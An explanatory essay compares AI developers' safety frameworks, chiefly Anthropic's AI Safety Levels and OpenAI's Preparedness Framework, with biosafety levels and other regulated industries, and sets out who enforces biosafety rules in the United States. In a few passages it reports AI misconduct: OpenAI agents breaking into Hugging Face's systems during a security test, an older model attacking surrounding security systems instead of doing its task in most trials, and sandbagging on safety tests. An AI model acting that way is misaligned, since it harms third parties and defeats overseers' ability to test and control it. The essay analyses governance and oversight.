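# Biosafety Levels, Nuclear Safety, Aviation and Defense in Depth as Models for AI Developers' Safety Frameworks

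## What developer safety frameworks are and how to test an analogy

A safety framework is a document in which a frontier developer, a company that builds the most capable general AI models, explains how it will assess and limit the catastrophic risks those models could bring. The best-known frontier developers are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The main risks they consider are biological and chemical weapons, large cyberattacks and AI systems that escape human control. Anthropic published the first framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. OpenAI followed that December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung observed in *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) that no universal standard defined how much risk was acceptable, so each developer set its own level.

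Developers' safety frameworks were new, and the companies used terms from older fields to explain them. Anthropic called its graded sets of safeguards AI Safety Levels and modeled them loosely on biosafety levels, the four grades of precaution in laboratories that handle infectious agents. OpenAI describes its protections as defense in depth, a phrase that nuclear engineers use for several successive barriers against one accident. It also wants to write safety cases, the structured arguments that operators in some hazardous industries must make before they are allowed to run a plant. In those older fields, someone outside the company can often read the argument, inspect the barrier or stop the work, but an AI company can adopt the terms without accepting any of that oversight.

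### How a framework works

Alaga and colleagues found that a typical framework has four parts. The developer identifies how its models could lead to a catastrophe, describes the tests that would reveal the dangerous abilities, lists the safeguards that each level of ability requires, and explains who makes sure that all this happens. A safeguard is any technical or organizational measure that lowers the risk, such as a filter on dangerous requests or protection against theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

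The if-then commitment ties the parts together. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, explained it in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, an American foreign-policy think tank. Under such a commitment, if a model has capability X, mitigations Y must be in place, and the developer will delay deployment or even development until they are. Karnofsky's example is a model that can coach a malicious person through making and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. A developer with such a model could deploy it only if a determined user would reliably fail to get that advice, and could store it only if terrorists would be very unlikely to steal the weights. A developer that could meet neither condition should not keep the model at all.

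Developer safety frameworks are appealing partly because people can sign the same commitment even if they disagree about when, or whether, dangerous models will arrive. Someone who expects such models next year can expect safeguards next year, while someone who thinks they will never arrive can expect to pay for little more than the tests.

The tests are the hard part. Karnofsky wrote that the ideal test would be to give determined amateurs basic equipment and the model, ask them to build and release a weapon, and compare them with a group that had no model. Nobody can run that experiment, so evaluators mostly set easier tasks, such as questions about biology and chemistry. A model that does badly on those is probably far from the threshold, but one that does well may still be unable to help an amateur build a weapon. Developers therefore try to leave a margin. Google DeepMind's *Frontier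 Safety Framework* (2026) includes "alert thresholds", which are meant to trigger before a model reaches the dangerous level.

The if-then structure of a safety framework is easiest to see in a capability threshold that a model has actually crossed. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) classifies a model as Critical for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target given only a stated goal. OpenAI then halts further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

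This was hypothetical for sixteen months. Then, on August 7, 2026, OpenAI published *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a notice that the company could no longer rule out the Critical level for Astra, a model still in development. OpenAI tightened protection of Astra's weights and the networks around it, monitored every use of the model as an agent, and paused internal work with Astra that did not meet the new controls.

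The evidence grew stronger over the next three weeks. Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. Because the answers might have been in its training data, OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws in the browser engine V8 that had become known only that summer. While working through it, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. In trials led by human experts, it broke out of a hardened browser and, on a hardened operating system, went from an ordinary user account to full control. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on September 1, gave Astra the company's first Critical designation. In it, OpenAI also judged the safeguards sufficient for release. OpenAI released the model and its *Safety overview* (2026) two days later.

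So the threshold did have an effect, since OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened the protections. But the framework calls for a halt, and OpenAI halted only some of the work. It did stop reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards) on its latest models for two weeks, but that pause followed a separate incident in which OpenAI agents, during a security test, broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), smaller training runs continued while the largest was on hold until August 28. The framework had left the Critical standard unspecified, and OpenAI decided for itself whether August's stricter controls met it. By August 18, it was already planning to revise the framework.

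### Levels and publishers

OpenAI has two capability levels, High and Critical. A model is High if it significantly increases the risk of severe harm by existing routes, and Critical if it opens a route with no ready precedent. Google DeepMind's Critical Capability Levels are the minimum abilities a model would need to cause severe harm in some foreseeable way. Since April 2026 it has also had Tracked Capability Levels, which it uses to identify significant risks at a lower level of ability.

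Developers label risk levels with words such as "High" and "Critical", but the same word can mean different things at different companies. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, compares the wording of their thresholds. Microsoft rates a model Critical if it significantly lowers the barriers for a low-skilled person to make and deliver a known biological weapon. OpenAI would probably rate a similar model High, because its Critical level for biology starts with new threats or a model that can do the whole job alone.

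METR counted twelve companies with published frameworks in December 2025: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. Many of them had promised to write one. Sixteen companies made that commitment at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and four joined later. Six signatories, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, had not published a framework when METR compiled its index, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Of the twelve published frameworks, nine define capability thresholds, and eight include the strongest response, stating conditions under which the developer would stop developing a model.

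Developers revise their frameworks often. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's, five of them from 2026. Developers are making these changes partly because California and the European Union have begun to require frameworks from large developers; OpenAI (2026) and Anthropic each wrote a separate document to meet the requirements. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), a report card from a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, credited five companies with new or fuller frameworks but still found that these had "weak teeth". Some lacked numerical thresholds, some lacked independent audits, and in some it was unclear who decides.

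### The comparisons developers have drawn

Biosafety levels are the most visible model borrowed from another industry, but Microsoft drew on different ones. Its *Advancing AI governance in Europe and internationally* (2023) proposed "safety brakes" for AI systems that control critical infrastructure, and compared them to the brakes that engineers have long built into elevators, school buses and high-speed trains. Microsoft proposed that the law require these brakes only for a narrow class of systems, and the comparison to something as familiar as an elevator made the requirement sound ordinary.

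In later work, starting in December 2024, Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI gathered independent experts on civil aviation, cybersecurity, financial services, genome editing, medical devices, nanoscience, nuclear energy and pharmaceuticals, and had them write case studies of how each field tests for risk. Microsoft's white paper *Learning from other domains to advance AI evaluation and testing* (2025) drew proposals for AI from the eight case studies. Consulting people who know an industry is a better way to find out where a comparison with it fails than borrowing a name from it, but it is slower, which may be why it came later.

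OpenAI has been fairly open about how far its safety practice is from that of the industries it takes as models. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, calls safety cases "an aspirational north star". It concedes that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power will be hard, because each new level of capability adds its own complexity. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published two months later, heads its account of safeguards with the phrase "defense in depth" and does not attach a similar qualification to it. Engineers in many fields now use that phrase, and perhaps nobody at OpenAI still thinks of it as a comparison.

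Outside researchers have used the same comparisons to criticize the companies. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34 percent, Cohere lowest at 8, and the median was 18. The researchers acknowledge that the field's youth may partly explain its low scores against industries with decades of practice. But youth cannot fully explain them, because a company that adopted the best existing commitment among its peers on every criterion would score 54 percent, three times the median. Much of the shortfall came from wording. Developers write that they "may consider" a pause or will act "as appropriate", and several measure their own risk against what competitors do, which would let safety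 standards fall across the whole industry. The scores cover only written commitments, and a company may do more or less than it writes down.

### Legible or legitimate

One use of an analogy is to make a developer's safety framework easier to understand. Someone who knows that a laboratory for dangerous viruses takes more precautions than a school laboratory will immediately understand that a higher AI Safety Level means stricter safeguards. This is useful, and it requires only that the two systems have the same general structure.

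It can also make the document look legitimate, as if it had gone through the kind of approval the older system involves. A reader who knows the term "safety case" from the nuclear industry may assume that a regulator has read the document and could have rejected it. The term carries these associations, even if nobody intends it to, unless the writer disclaims them, as OpenAI partly did with its north star.

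It is uncertain how strongly such associations influence people. The best-known experiments on metaphor and policy are about crime. In *Metaphors We Think With* (2011), Paul Thibodeau and Lera Boroditsky had people read a short report on crime in an invented city. The report called crime a beast for some readers and a virus for others, but gave the same statistics. Readers of the "beast" version were more likely to propose policing and punishment, by a little under 20 percentage points. Gerard Steen and colleagues ran four follow-up experiments in 2014, which included a version with no metaphor, and found no effect of the metaphor. The worry that AI developers' frameworks borrow legitimacy from other fields is reasonable, but no published experiment appears to have tested whether a borrowed term such as "safety level" makes readers trust a framework more or want regulation less.

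### Taking an analogy apart

In *Models and Analogies in Science* (1963), the British philosopher of science Mary Hesse offered a useful way to test an analogy. Physicists had pictured a gas as a crowd of tiny billiard balls. Hesse called the properties that balls and molecules share, such as moving and colliding, the positive analogy. Properties they don't share, such as color, make up the negative analogy. Properties that nobody can yet place in either group form the neutral analogy, which Hesse thought made a model useful in research because it suggests what to look for next.

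Microsoft's safety brake analogy can be divided in the same way. The positive analogy is that elevator brakes and AI brakes both stop a system in an emergency when the ordinary controls have failed, which is why the phrase works. The negative analogy concerns how the system behaves. When an elevator car falls too fast, clamps grip the rails, and the car does nothing to resist them. It also behaves the same during an inspection as at any other time. AI models may differ on both counts. OpenAI's framework has a research category for "sandbagging", where a model performs differently in a safety test than it would in real use. And in trials that OpenAI built after the Hugging Face incident, its older model GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its production safeguards, targeted the surrounding security systems instead of doing its assigned task in 56 percent of tests. Astra never did this, so the difference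 from elevators may shrink as training improves, but AI developers, unlike elevator engineers, still have to check for it.

The neutral analogy includes whether stopping is safe. A stopped elevator is a nuisance, but a power grid whose controller shuts itself off could be worse off than before or could run well enough under manual control, and engineers would have to find out grid by grid. A physicist treats such unknowns as experiments to run, while the reader of a policy paper is more likely to assume, without noticing, that what holds for elevators holds here too.

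Elevator brakes have one more property, which has nothing to do with steel. In many places an inspector has to pass the elevator before the public may ride in it, and can take it out of service afterwards. A comparison between two pieces of engineering easily leaves this out, and it is where borrowed legitimacy would have to be earned. Five questions bring it back in, for any industry:

1. Who writes the rule?
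2. Who checks compliance?
3. Who can refuse permission?
4. What does a breach cost?
5. Who investigates failures?

For Astra, the answer to most of these questions is OpenAI. It wrote the threshold and ran the tests, although it also committed to having government agencies and selected safety organizations test the model. Under the framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects its advice, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. No public authority takes part in these steps. California law allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a developer's own framework, but Stelling and colleagues note that it remains unclear what would count as a violation. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, OpenAI promised to write its own technical report on what it had learned.

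## How biosafety levels work and who enforces them

The four biosafety levels (BSLs) that Anthropic took as a loose model each combine laboratory practices, equipment and building features. They come from an American manual, *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories* (BMBL), which the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) have published since 1984. The levels are guidance, but federal law requires precautions for a limited list of dangerous agents, and the conditions attached to research grants cover some of the rest.

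### The four levels

Each level keeps the precautions of the level below and adds to them. BSL-1 is for well-understood organisms that do not consistently make healthy adults ill, such as harmless strains of the gut bacterium *E. coli*. Staff can work at an open bench. They wash their hands, clean the work surfaces and keep food and drink out of the room. The current edition of the manual, the sixth, added tying back long hair to these precautions, according to the *Summary of Changes to the Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories* (2021) by ABSA International, an association of biosafety professionals.

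BSL-2 covers agents that cause human disease and pose a moderate hazard. The example in CDC training material is *Staphylococcus aureus*, a common cause of skin and wound infections. Staff train specifically to handle disease-causing organisms, and the laboratory restricts access while they work. They do anything that might splash or create an aerosol (a mist of fine droplets) inside a biosafety cabinet, a ventilated enclosure that draws air away from the worker and filters it.

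BSL-3 is for agents that can cause serious or fatal disease when inhaled, such as the tuberculosis bacterium. The laboratory is behind two sets of self-closing doors, and its ventilation draws air inward to keep these agents out of the corridor. Staff open live material only inside a biosafety cabinet and wear respirators when the work requires them. The manual recommends testing the facility every year to confirm that these protections still work.

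BSL-4 is for agents that spread through the air in a laboratory, often kill, and have no vaccine or treatment, and for related agents whose risk is unknown. Marburg virus, a relative of Ebola, is a BSL-4 agent. Workers change clothes, pass through airlocks, wear full-body suits with their own air supply, and shower on the way out. The walls, floor and ceiling form a sealed shell, and staff decontaminate all waste before it leaves. Only eight American institutions had approval for BSL-4 work with the most tightly regulated agents in 2024.

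### How a laboratory arrives at a level

A biosafety level (BSL) describes a laboratory and the work done in it. Organisms have a separate scale, the risk group, which also runs from 1 to 4. NIH assigns an agent to a group by how ill it makes a healthy adult and whether doctors can prevent or treat the disease. St. Olaf College's guide *Risk Groups* summarizes the four groups as "Don't Drink It!", "Don't Touch It!", "Don't Breathe It!" and "Don't Do It!" The numbers on the two scales often match, so people confuse them and speak of "a BSL-4 virus". According to the trade magazine Lab Manager, the World Health Organization addressed this confusion directly in the 2020 edition of its laboratory manual.

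Laboratories choose a biosafety level through a risk assessment, which the BMBL lays out in six steps. For *Burkholderia pseudomallei*, a soil bacterium that causes the tropical disease melioidosis, the laboratory first considers how the bacterium infects people, how small a dose is enough, how severe the disease is and whether drugs work against it. It then considers the procedures, because spinning a tube in a centrifuge or injecting an animal can spread bacteria in ways that leaving the tube in a rack cannot. In the third step, it picks a level and any extra precautions. The BMBL recommends BSL-2 for starting a culture from a patient's sample and BSL-3 for most other handling of contaminated material, so the same hospital may need two levels for one organism.

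In the fourth step, a biosafety professional, a person who knows the organism, and the institution's biosafety committee review the plan before work starts. Stony Brook University strongly recommends this review to its researchers. The laboratory then checks that its staff are competent and its equipment is sound, and it revisits the whole assessment at intervals to see whether anything has changed.

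The recommended biosafety level can depend on the people involved as well as the procedure. The sixth edition recommends BSL-3 for the Central European form of tick-borne encephalitis virus, provided that everyone at risk has been vaccinated. The level can also change over time. The same edition lowered the recommended containment for West Nile virus to BSL-2, although St. Olaf lists that virus in Risk Group 3.

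The institution doing the work makes the final judgment about which biosafety level applies. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Laboratory Biosafety and Biosecurity* (2024), a report by the research arm of the US Congress, the institution chooses the level in consultation with the scientist who leads the project. This makes sense technically, because the people on site know the procedures best. It also means that the institution decides whether it needs a stricter laboratory, which it would have to pay for.

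### An advisory manual

The foreword to CDC's *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories (BMBL) 6th Edition*, published in 2020, calls the manual "an advisory document" and says it is not intended as regulation, "although we recognize that some may use it in that way". The reason it gives is that no single book could list every combination of organism, procedure and precaution, so the manual offers a method for working out the risk.

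Jeff Potts, who edited the sixth edition with Paul Meechan, put it more bluntly in slides introducing the edition: "there are no BMBL police". According to his slides, the editors also removed "should" and "must" from the recommendations for laboratories, so that a supervisor who "must enforce" the access policy in the old text "enforces" it in the new one. The change was incomplete. ABSA International's reviewers found that the editors had changed "should" to "must" or "is" in the pages on animal work at BSL-4.

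No binding building code backs the manual either. In 2013, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, reported that the United States had no national standards for designing, building or operating high-containment laboratories.

### What makes the levels binding

Two other sets of rules give the manual much of its practical force. The NIH Guidelines govern research with DNA or RNA that scientists have recombined or synthesized, at institutions that receive NIH money for such work. The Select Agent Regulations cover a list of especially dangerous organisms and toxins, regardless of who funds the research. The answers to the five enforcement questions differ greatly between the two.

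| | BMBL | NIH Guidelines | Select Agent Regulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the rule? | CDC and NIH, as advice | NIH, as a condition of funding | The federal health and agriculture departments, under laws from 2002 |
| Who checks compliance? | The institution | The institution's biosafety committee, with reports to NIH | Federal inspectors |
| Who can refuse permission? | The institution | The committee, and NIH for a few kinds of experiment | The Federal Select Agent Program |
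| What does a breach cost? | Nothing by itself | Possible loss of funding | Possible loss of registration, fines, prosecution |
| Who investigates failures? | The institution | The institution, which reports to NIH | The program, departmental investigators and the FBI |

Congress passed the select agent laws after someone mailed anthrax spores to politicians and journalists in 2001. The CDC and the Department of Agriculture jointly run the Federal Select Agent Program, which keeps the list of regulated agents. The list had 68 entries in August 2024, including anthrax, Ebola virus, ricin and several diseases of livestock and crops. Nobody may possess, use or transfer a listed agent without registering.

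An applicant names the agents, the rooms, the work and every person who will have access. The FBI checks each of those people against criminal and other records. Inspectors then visit the site, and the program issues a certificate only once the applicant meets every requirement. This can take years, as it did for one application from 2019 that was approved in 2024. A registration normally lasts up to three years. Certain experiments need separate permission, such as those that give a listed agent a drug resistance that it does not acquire naturally and that could make the disease harder to control.

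A biosafety level can also acquire legal force this way. Each registered laboratory must write a biosafety plan, and the regulations cite the BMBL as guidance. The program reviews the plan, and inspectors, who may arrive unannounced, check that the laboratory follows the regulations. A laboratory with serious failings can enter a voluntary correction program. If it declines, it has 30 days to fix the problems before it risks suspension or revocation of its registration. The program can also refer a case to other federal investigators, who may seek fines of up to $250,000 for an individual and $500,000 for an institution, before adjustments for inflation. Possessing a listed agent without registration can also be a crime.

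The program carried out 196 inspections in 2024 and oversaw 230 registered institutions at the end of that year. It did not suspend or revoke any registrations. It referred one case, over inventory and record-keeping, to the Department of Agriculture's investigators. It also notified the FBI of 14 security matters, most of them losses caused by poor records. The program takes the small number of problems as evidence that most institutions comply. That may well be right, but the program can count only the failures that its inspectors find or that someone reports.

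As a condition of NIH funding for genetic research, an institution agrees to apply the NIH Guidelines to all such research on its premises, including projects that someone else pays for. Its Institutional Biosafety Committee reviews the experiments and the containment they need. The committee has at least five members, at least two of whom must have no other tie to the institution. The institution appoints the committee, so supervision is mostly internal, and NIH plays a background role. Under the current rules, institutions must report significant accidents and violations within 30 days, and some exposures immediately. The public can obtain the reports under freedom-of-information law.

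### Which laboratories fall outside

Neither set of rules covers a privately funded laboratory that handles no select agents and is at an institution without the relevant federal grants. General workplace-safety law still applies, but the laboratory can open without a federal biosafety inspector's approval. The Congressional Research Service found that, beyond the select agent program, no overarching federal law on laboratory biosafety has enforceable penalties.

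The tuberculosis bacterium, the standard reason to build a BSL-3 laboratory, is not a select agent. The ordinary virus that causes COVID-19 is not one either, although certain laboratory-made hybrids of it and the original SARS virus are. A company could therefore work with the tuberculosis bacterium or the ordinary COVID-19 virus at BSL-3 without registering. Only select agent laboratories have to register, so the country may have more high-containment laboratories than the program's figures show (181 institutions had approval for BSL-3 work in 2024).

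Many institutions do more than they have to. Universities often ask their biosafety committees to review all work with hazardous organisms, including work the NIH Guidelines do not cover, and some federal agencies make following the BMBL a condition of their grants. These practices extend the manual's influence well beyond its legal reach, but an institution can drop a voluntary review at any time.

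### What changed after May 2025

On May 5, 2025, President Trump signed the executive order *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (White House, 2025). It mainly targeted dangerous gain-of-function research, which makes a biological agent more harmful, for example by helping it spread or resist drugs. Two days later, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*, NIH announced that it would not accept new funding applications for such work. It later paused existing projects that might fall into this category.

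The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) set the permanent rules in July 2026. It prohibits federal funding for research that seeks or risks any of seven outcomes, such as making an agent more transmissible or recreating an extinct one, if the results could do significant harm to society. Earlier policies relied mainly on lists of organisms. Scientists seeking federal funding must now state in writing whether their project falls under the new definition. Borderline projects go to the institution's review panel and then to a single federal review body, which can also audit up to a quarter of the statements that a project carries no such risk.

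Penalties became heavier too. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its current federal funding and its eligibility for life sciences funding for up to five years. Grant recipients must also agree that their compliance is "material" to the government's decision to pay them. The term comes from the False Claims Act, which the government uses to recover money obtained dishonestly, so a false statement about an experiment could lead to a fraud case.

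But the policy still depends on federal money. It "strongly encourages" institutions without federal funding to set up equivalent oversight, and failing to do so may count against them if they later apply for it. According to a footnote, stopping all such research would take a new statute. Purely computational work, including building software that designs new biological agents, stays permitted unless it involves a foreign entity on a government list of concern. The Select Agent Regulations did not change. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a notice dated July 28, kept the flagged projects on hold until the agency had its own procedures in place.

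A less dramatic proposal might affect more laboratories. In August 2026, NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposed a draft policy to replace the NIH Guidelines, with comments due by October 19. The draft would cover biohazards in general, including unmodified disease-causing organisms, so ordinary tuberculosis research at an NIH-supported university would come under the rules. Institutions would have to give NIH a written assurance of compliance, which NIH would have to approve every four years, according to a table of changes from NIH (2026). These rules too would be a condition of funding, so they would not cover a private laboratory without NIH support.

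### Three breaches

In February 2006 a researcher at Texas A&M University caught brucellosis, a bacterial disease of livestock that also infects people, after helping to clean a chamber used to expose animals to airborne bacteria. The select agent rules required the university to tell the CDC immediately. It did so more than a year later, after the Sunshine Project, a small group that campaigned against biological weapons, had filed public-records requests. The university had also failed to report signs that other workers had been exposed to Q fever, another select agent disease. The CDC suspended all of the university's select agent research in mid-2007, and in February 2008 the university agreed to pay $1 million, then the largest penalty in the program's history.

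The CDC had its own accident in June 2014. Staff in a BSL-3 laboratory in Atlanta treated anthrax bacteria with acid, checked for growth after 24 hours, saw none and sent the material to colleagues in BSL-2 laboratories. A week later someone noticed bacteria growing on a plate left in the incubator. About 80 employees might have been exposed, and many took antibiotics, but nobody fell ill. In its inquiry, the CDC mainly blamed the lack of an approved written plan for the experiment. The agency closed the laboratory, whose head later resigned, and stopped transfers of biological material out of all its BSL-3 and BSL-4 laboratories. Because the CDC could hardly regulate itself, Department of Agriculture inspectors also investigated.

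The BSL-2 laboratories were suitable for dead anthrax, which their staff thought they had. A biosafety level protects people only if they are right about what they are handling. The sixth edition of the BMBL, published six years later, added an appendix on how to kill organisms and confirm that they are dead.

In May 2018, a flood damaged the steam plant that sterilized wastewater from the US Army's main infectious disease laboratory, at Fort Detrick in Maryland, and the Army switched to a chemical system. CDC inspectors visited in June 2019 and found mechanical problems with the new system and staff who did not consistently follow procedures. In July the CDC, a civilian agency, halted the laboratory's select agent work, although there was no known infection or release outside the laboratory. Some research resumed about four months later, in November, and the laboratory regained its full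 registration in March 2020. For a research institute, a suspension like this is probably a stronger threat than the fine.

### How often things go wrong

The select agent program received 273 reports of releases in 2024. The term "release" covers even a needlestick, a bite from an infected animal or a spill outside a cabinet. In 42 cases the program agreed that there was little or no risk of exposure. In 224 of the others, institutions offered medical care or monitoring to a total of 945 people. None of them became ill, and no infection spread to anyone else. The program also received nine reports of losses and none of theft.

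Only 83 of the releases happened at registered institutions. The other 190 happened at unregistered ones, such as hospital laboratories that opened a patient's sample and learned later what was in it, and involved 876 of the 945 people. This suggests that many exposures happen where staff did not know they needed the higher level. It does not prove that registration makes a laboratory safer, because the two groups do different work and nobody knows how many samples the unregistered laboratories handled.

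For other organisms there is no comparable national count. In *Laboratory-acquired infections and pathogen escapes worldwide between 2000 and 2021* (2024), Stuart Blacksell and colleagues searched journals and news reports and found 309 infected people, eight deaths and 16 escapes of a pathogen from a laboratory. One type of *Salmonella*, a BSL-2 organism that is not a select agent, caused half of the infections. The true totals are surely higher, because laboratories have little reason to publish their accidents and a worker with a stomach upset may never learn where it came from. The figures also cannot be used to calculate the risk of any particular kind of work, because there is no count of laboratories or hours worked.

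Even the best safety records depend on which organisms the law covers. The select agent program reports no deaths among laboratory workers from select agents in regulated laboratories since it began in 2003. In 2009 Malcolm Casadaban, a geneticist at the University of Chicago, died of plague after working with a weakened strain of the bacterium, which the program had exempted because it seemed harmless to healthy people. The strain was weak because it could not take up iron well. The autopsy showed that Casadaban had hemochromatosis, an inherited condition that causes iron to build up in the body, and this may have given the bacteria the iron they needed. The program's record does not include his death because the strain was exempt.

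## Anthropic's AI Safety Levels as a copy of biosafety levels

Anthropic (2023) introduced the AI Safety Levels (ASLs) in version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in September 2023 and described them as "modeled loosely" on the American biosafety levels. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, devised them, according to *Dario Amodei's prepared remarks from the UK AI Safety Summit*. Like the biosafety manual, the policy sets stricter precautions at each higher level, but it has no equivalent of the federal inspectors who check laboratories that handle anthrax.

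The policy covers only catastrophes. Anthropic defined these as large-scale devastation, such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, that an AI model directly causes and that would not have happened without it.

### The levels in version 1.0

Each level combines two kinds of safeguard. Containment measures address the danger of merely having a model, since someone could steal it or it could escape during internal work. Anthropic must put them in place before training a model of that level. Deployment measures address the danger of people, including Anthropic's own staff, using the model, and must be ready before that use begins.

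ASL-1 is for models that obviously could not cause a catastrophe, such as a 2018 language model or a program that only plays chess. It requires no safeguards.

Anthropic placed Claude 2, its best model at the time, at ASL-2, and thought every rival model probably belonged there too. Models at this level show early signs of dangerous abilities. They might give information about biological weapons that a search engine would not find, but too unreliably to be useful in practice. For containment, Anthropic promised to protect the weights against opportunistic thieves, limit access to staff who needed it and watch for insider threats. For deployment, it promised to publish a description of each significant new model, forbid dangerous uses, train its models to refuse harmful requests and run automatic filters over prompts and answers. It had already promised the White House much of this in July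 2023.

A model could reach ASL-3 in two ways. It could substantially raise the risk of a deliberate catastrophe above what search engines and textbooks already allowed. Or it could show early signs of being able to copy itself and keep running without human help. To test for these signs, Anthropic drafted five sample tasks, each of which would take a human expert two to eight hours. One was to write a simple worm, a program that spreads by itself, and get it onto badly protected computers in a test network. A model passed a task if it succeeded once in ten attempts, and it met the threshold if it passed half of the tasks.

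ASL-3 security had to make it unlikely that criminals or terrorists could steal the model, and expensive even for states to do so. Before release, world-class experts had to attack the model's safeguards (red-teaming) and fail to get help that would significantly enable a catastrophe. Anthropic expected red-teaming to take at least "many dozens of hours" for each topic. Anthropic would also monitor use of the model, including its own, and keep the records for at least 30 days.

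Anthropic did not define ASL-4. Its early guess was that the level would cover a model that had become the main source of danger in some area of national security, such as cyberattacks, or one that could keep itself running in the real world indefinitely unless people made a focused effort to stop it. The company promised to define ASL-4 before it trained an ASL-3 model, ASL-5 before it trained an ASL-4 model, and so on.

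### The commitment to pause

Anthropic also promised to pause training or delay release whenever it could build more capable models faster than it could protect them, and to manage its finances so that it could afford to stop. It appointed a Responsible Scaling Officer, a single employee answerable for carrying out the policy. *Vaniver's thoughts on Anthropic's RSP*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong, praised both the promise and the appointment as signs of real commitment.

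To stop in time, Anthropic had to notice a dangerous ability before it fully developed. Amodei told the summit that most industries didn't face this problem, and asked the audience to imagine a new car that might spontaneously acquire a rocket boost. Anthropic planned to test its models every three months and after every fourfold increase in "effective compute", roughly the amount of computation used in training, adjusted for better methods. It set the tests to trigger early, aiming for a sixfold gap in effective compute between the trigger and the real danger.

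If a model falls just short of the trigger at one test and has grown fourfold by the next, the second test triggers while the model could still grow by another factor of 1.5 before becoming dangerous. This calculation depends on knowing how far below the danger level the tests trigger. Anthropic dropped the sixfold buffer in October 2024, and according to the change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the science of testing was not mature enough to support a precise buffer.

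If a model triggered a test and the next level's containment measures were ready, Anthropic would apply them and continue training. If the measures weren't ready, it would stop training and work out whether the test had been too sensitive. If the model had already passed the real threshold, Anthropic would lock down the weights immediately, and its leaders would decide whether to delete them. Anthropic could also loosen the rules after consulting governments in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state rushing toward a global catastrophe.

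### What Anthropic wrote about the comparison

Anthropic said in a footnote that "ASL-3" primarily means a set of safety measures, as BSL-3 does. It said it was also useful to call a model that needed those measures an "ASL-3 model", and did so throughout the policy. Biologists classify organisms separately, using risk groups, but Anthropic used one set of numbers for both the hazard and the precautions.

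Other people soon used the ASLs mainly as a scale of hazard. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), a paper on proving that AI systems are safe, adopted them to classify such systems. Amodei treated the biosafety levels in a similar way, describing them as "how dangerous various pathogens are" in a public conversation transcribed in The Singju Post's *The Future of U.S. AI Leadership with Dario Amodei of Anthropic*. By 2026 Anthropic was using "ASL" only for safeguards.

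Anthropic acknowledged several differences between its levels and biosafety levels. The highest biosafety levels are for pathogens that exist, while the higher ASLs were for systems that nobody had built. Biosafety stops at level 4, but Anthropic thought there would probably be levels beyond ASL-4. In its announcement of the policy, Anthropic also contrasted "the relatively stable BSL system" with its own levels, which it expected to revise quickly. These caveats all concern uncertainty about future models. Anthropic did not include the fact that some biosafety rules have the force of law, although Amodei did tell the summit that policies like Anthropic's were a prototype for regulation and not a substitute for it.

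*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (2026) proposes five "Biosecurity Data Levels" for restricting data that could teach AI models to design dangerous viruses. It also borrows its naming from biosafety levels, but states that there is "no other relationship between the two systems".

### Where the comparison holds

Matching safety measures to risk makes as much sense for AI models as for microbes. A lab doesn't need an airlock to grow harmless *E. coli*, just as a developer doesn't need protection against foreign spies to run a chess program. A developer with only one standard would either waste money on harmless models or protect the dangerous ones too little.

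In both systems, each level also keeps the requirements of the levels below it. A BSL-3 laboratory still follows the hygiene rules of BSL-1, and an ASL-3 model must still meet all the ASL-2 requirements.

Perhaps the most useful practice Anthropic borrowed from biosafety was choosing precautions before the work starts, because a company that decides what is safe enough a week before a launch will find it harder to be strict. A biosafety committee reviews an experiment before it begins. Anthropic likewise required containment measures for training and deployment measures for release, and it wrote down the conditions for ASL-3 before it had an ASL-3 model ready to launch.

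Both systems also favor caution when evidence is missing. According to *Biosafety regulations (BMBL) and their relevance for AI*, a forum post that summarizes the American manual, when there is too little data to judge a risk, laboratories should use safeguards that may be stricter than necessary. Anthropic did this in 2025, when it applied ASL-3 protections to a new Claude model. It later explained that it could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people with a basic scientific education develop weapons. In TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, said that Anthropic was not claiming to know that the model was risky, and that it could return the model to ASL-2 if further tests allowed.

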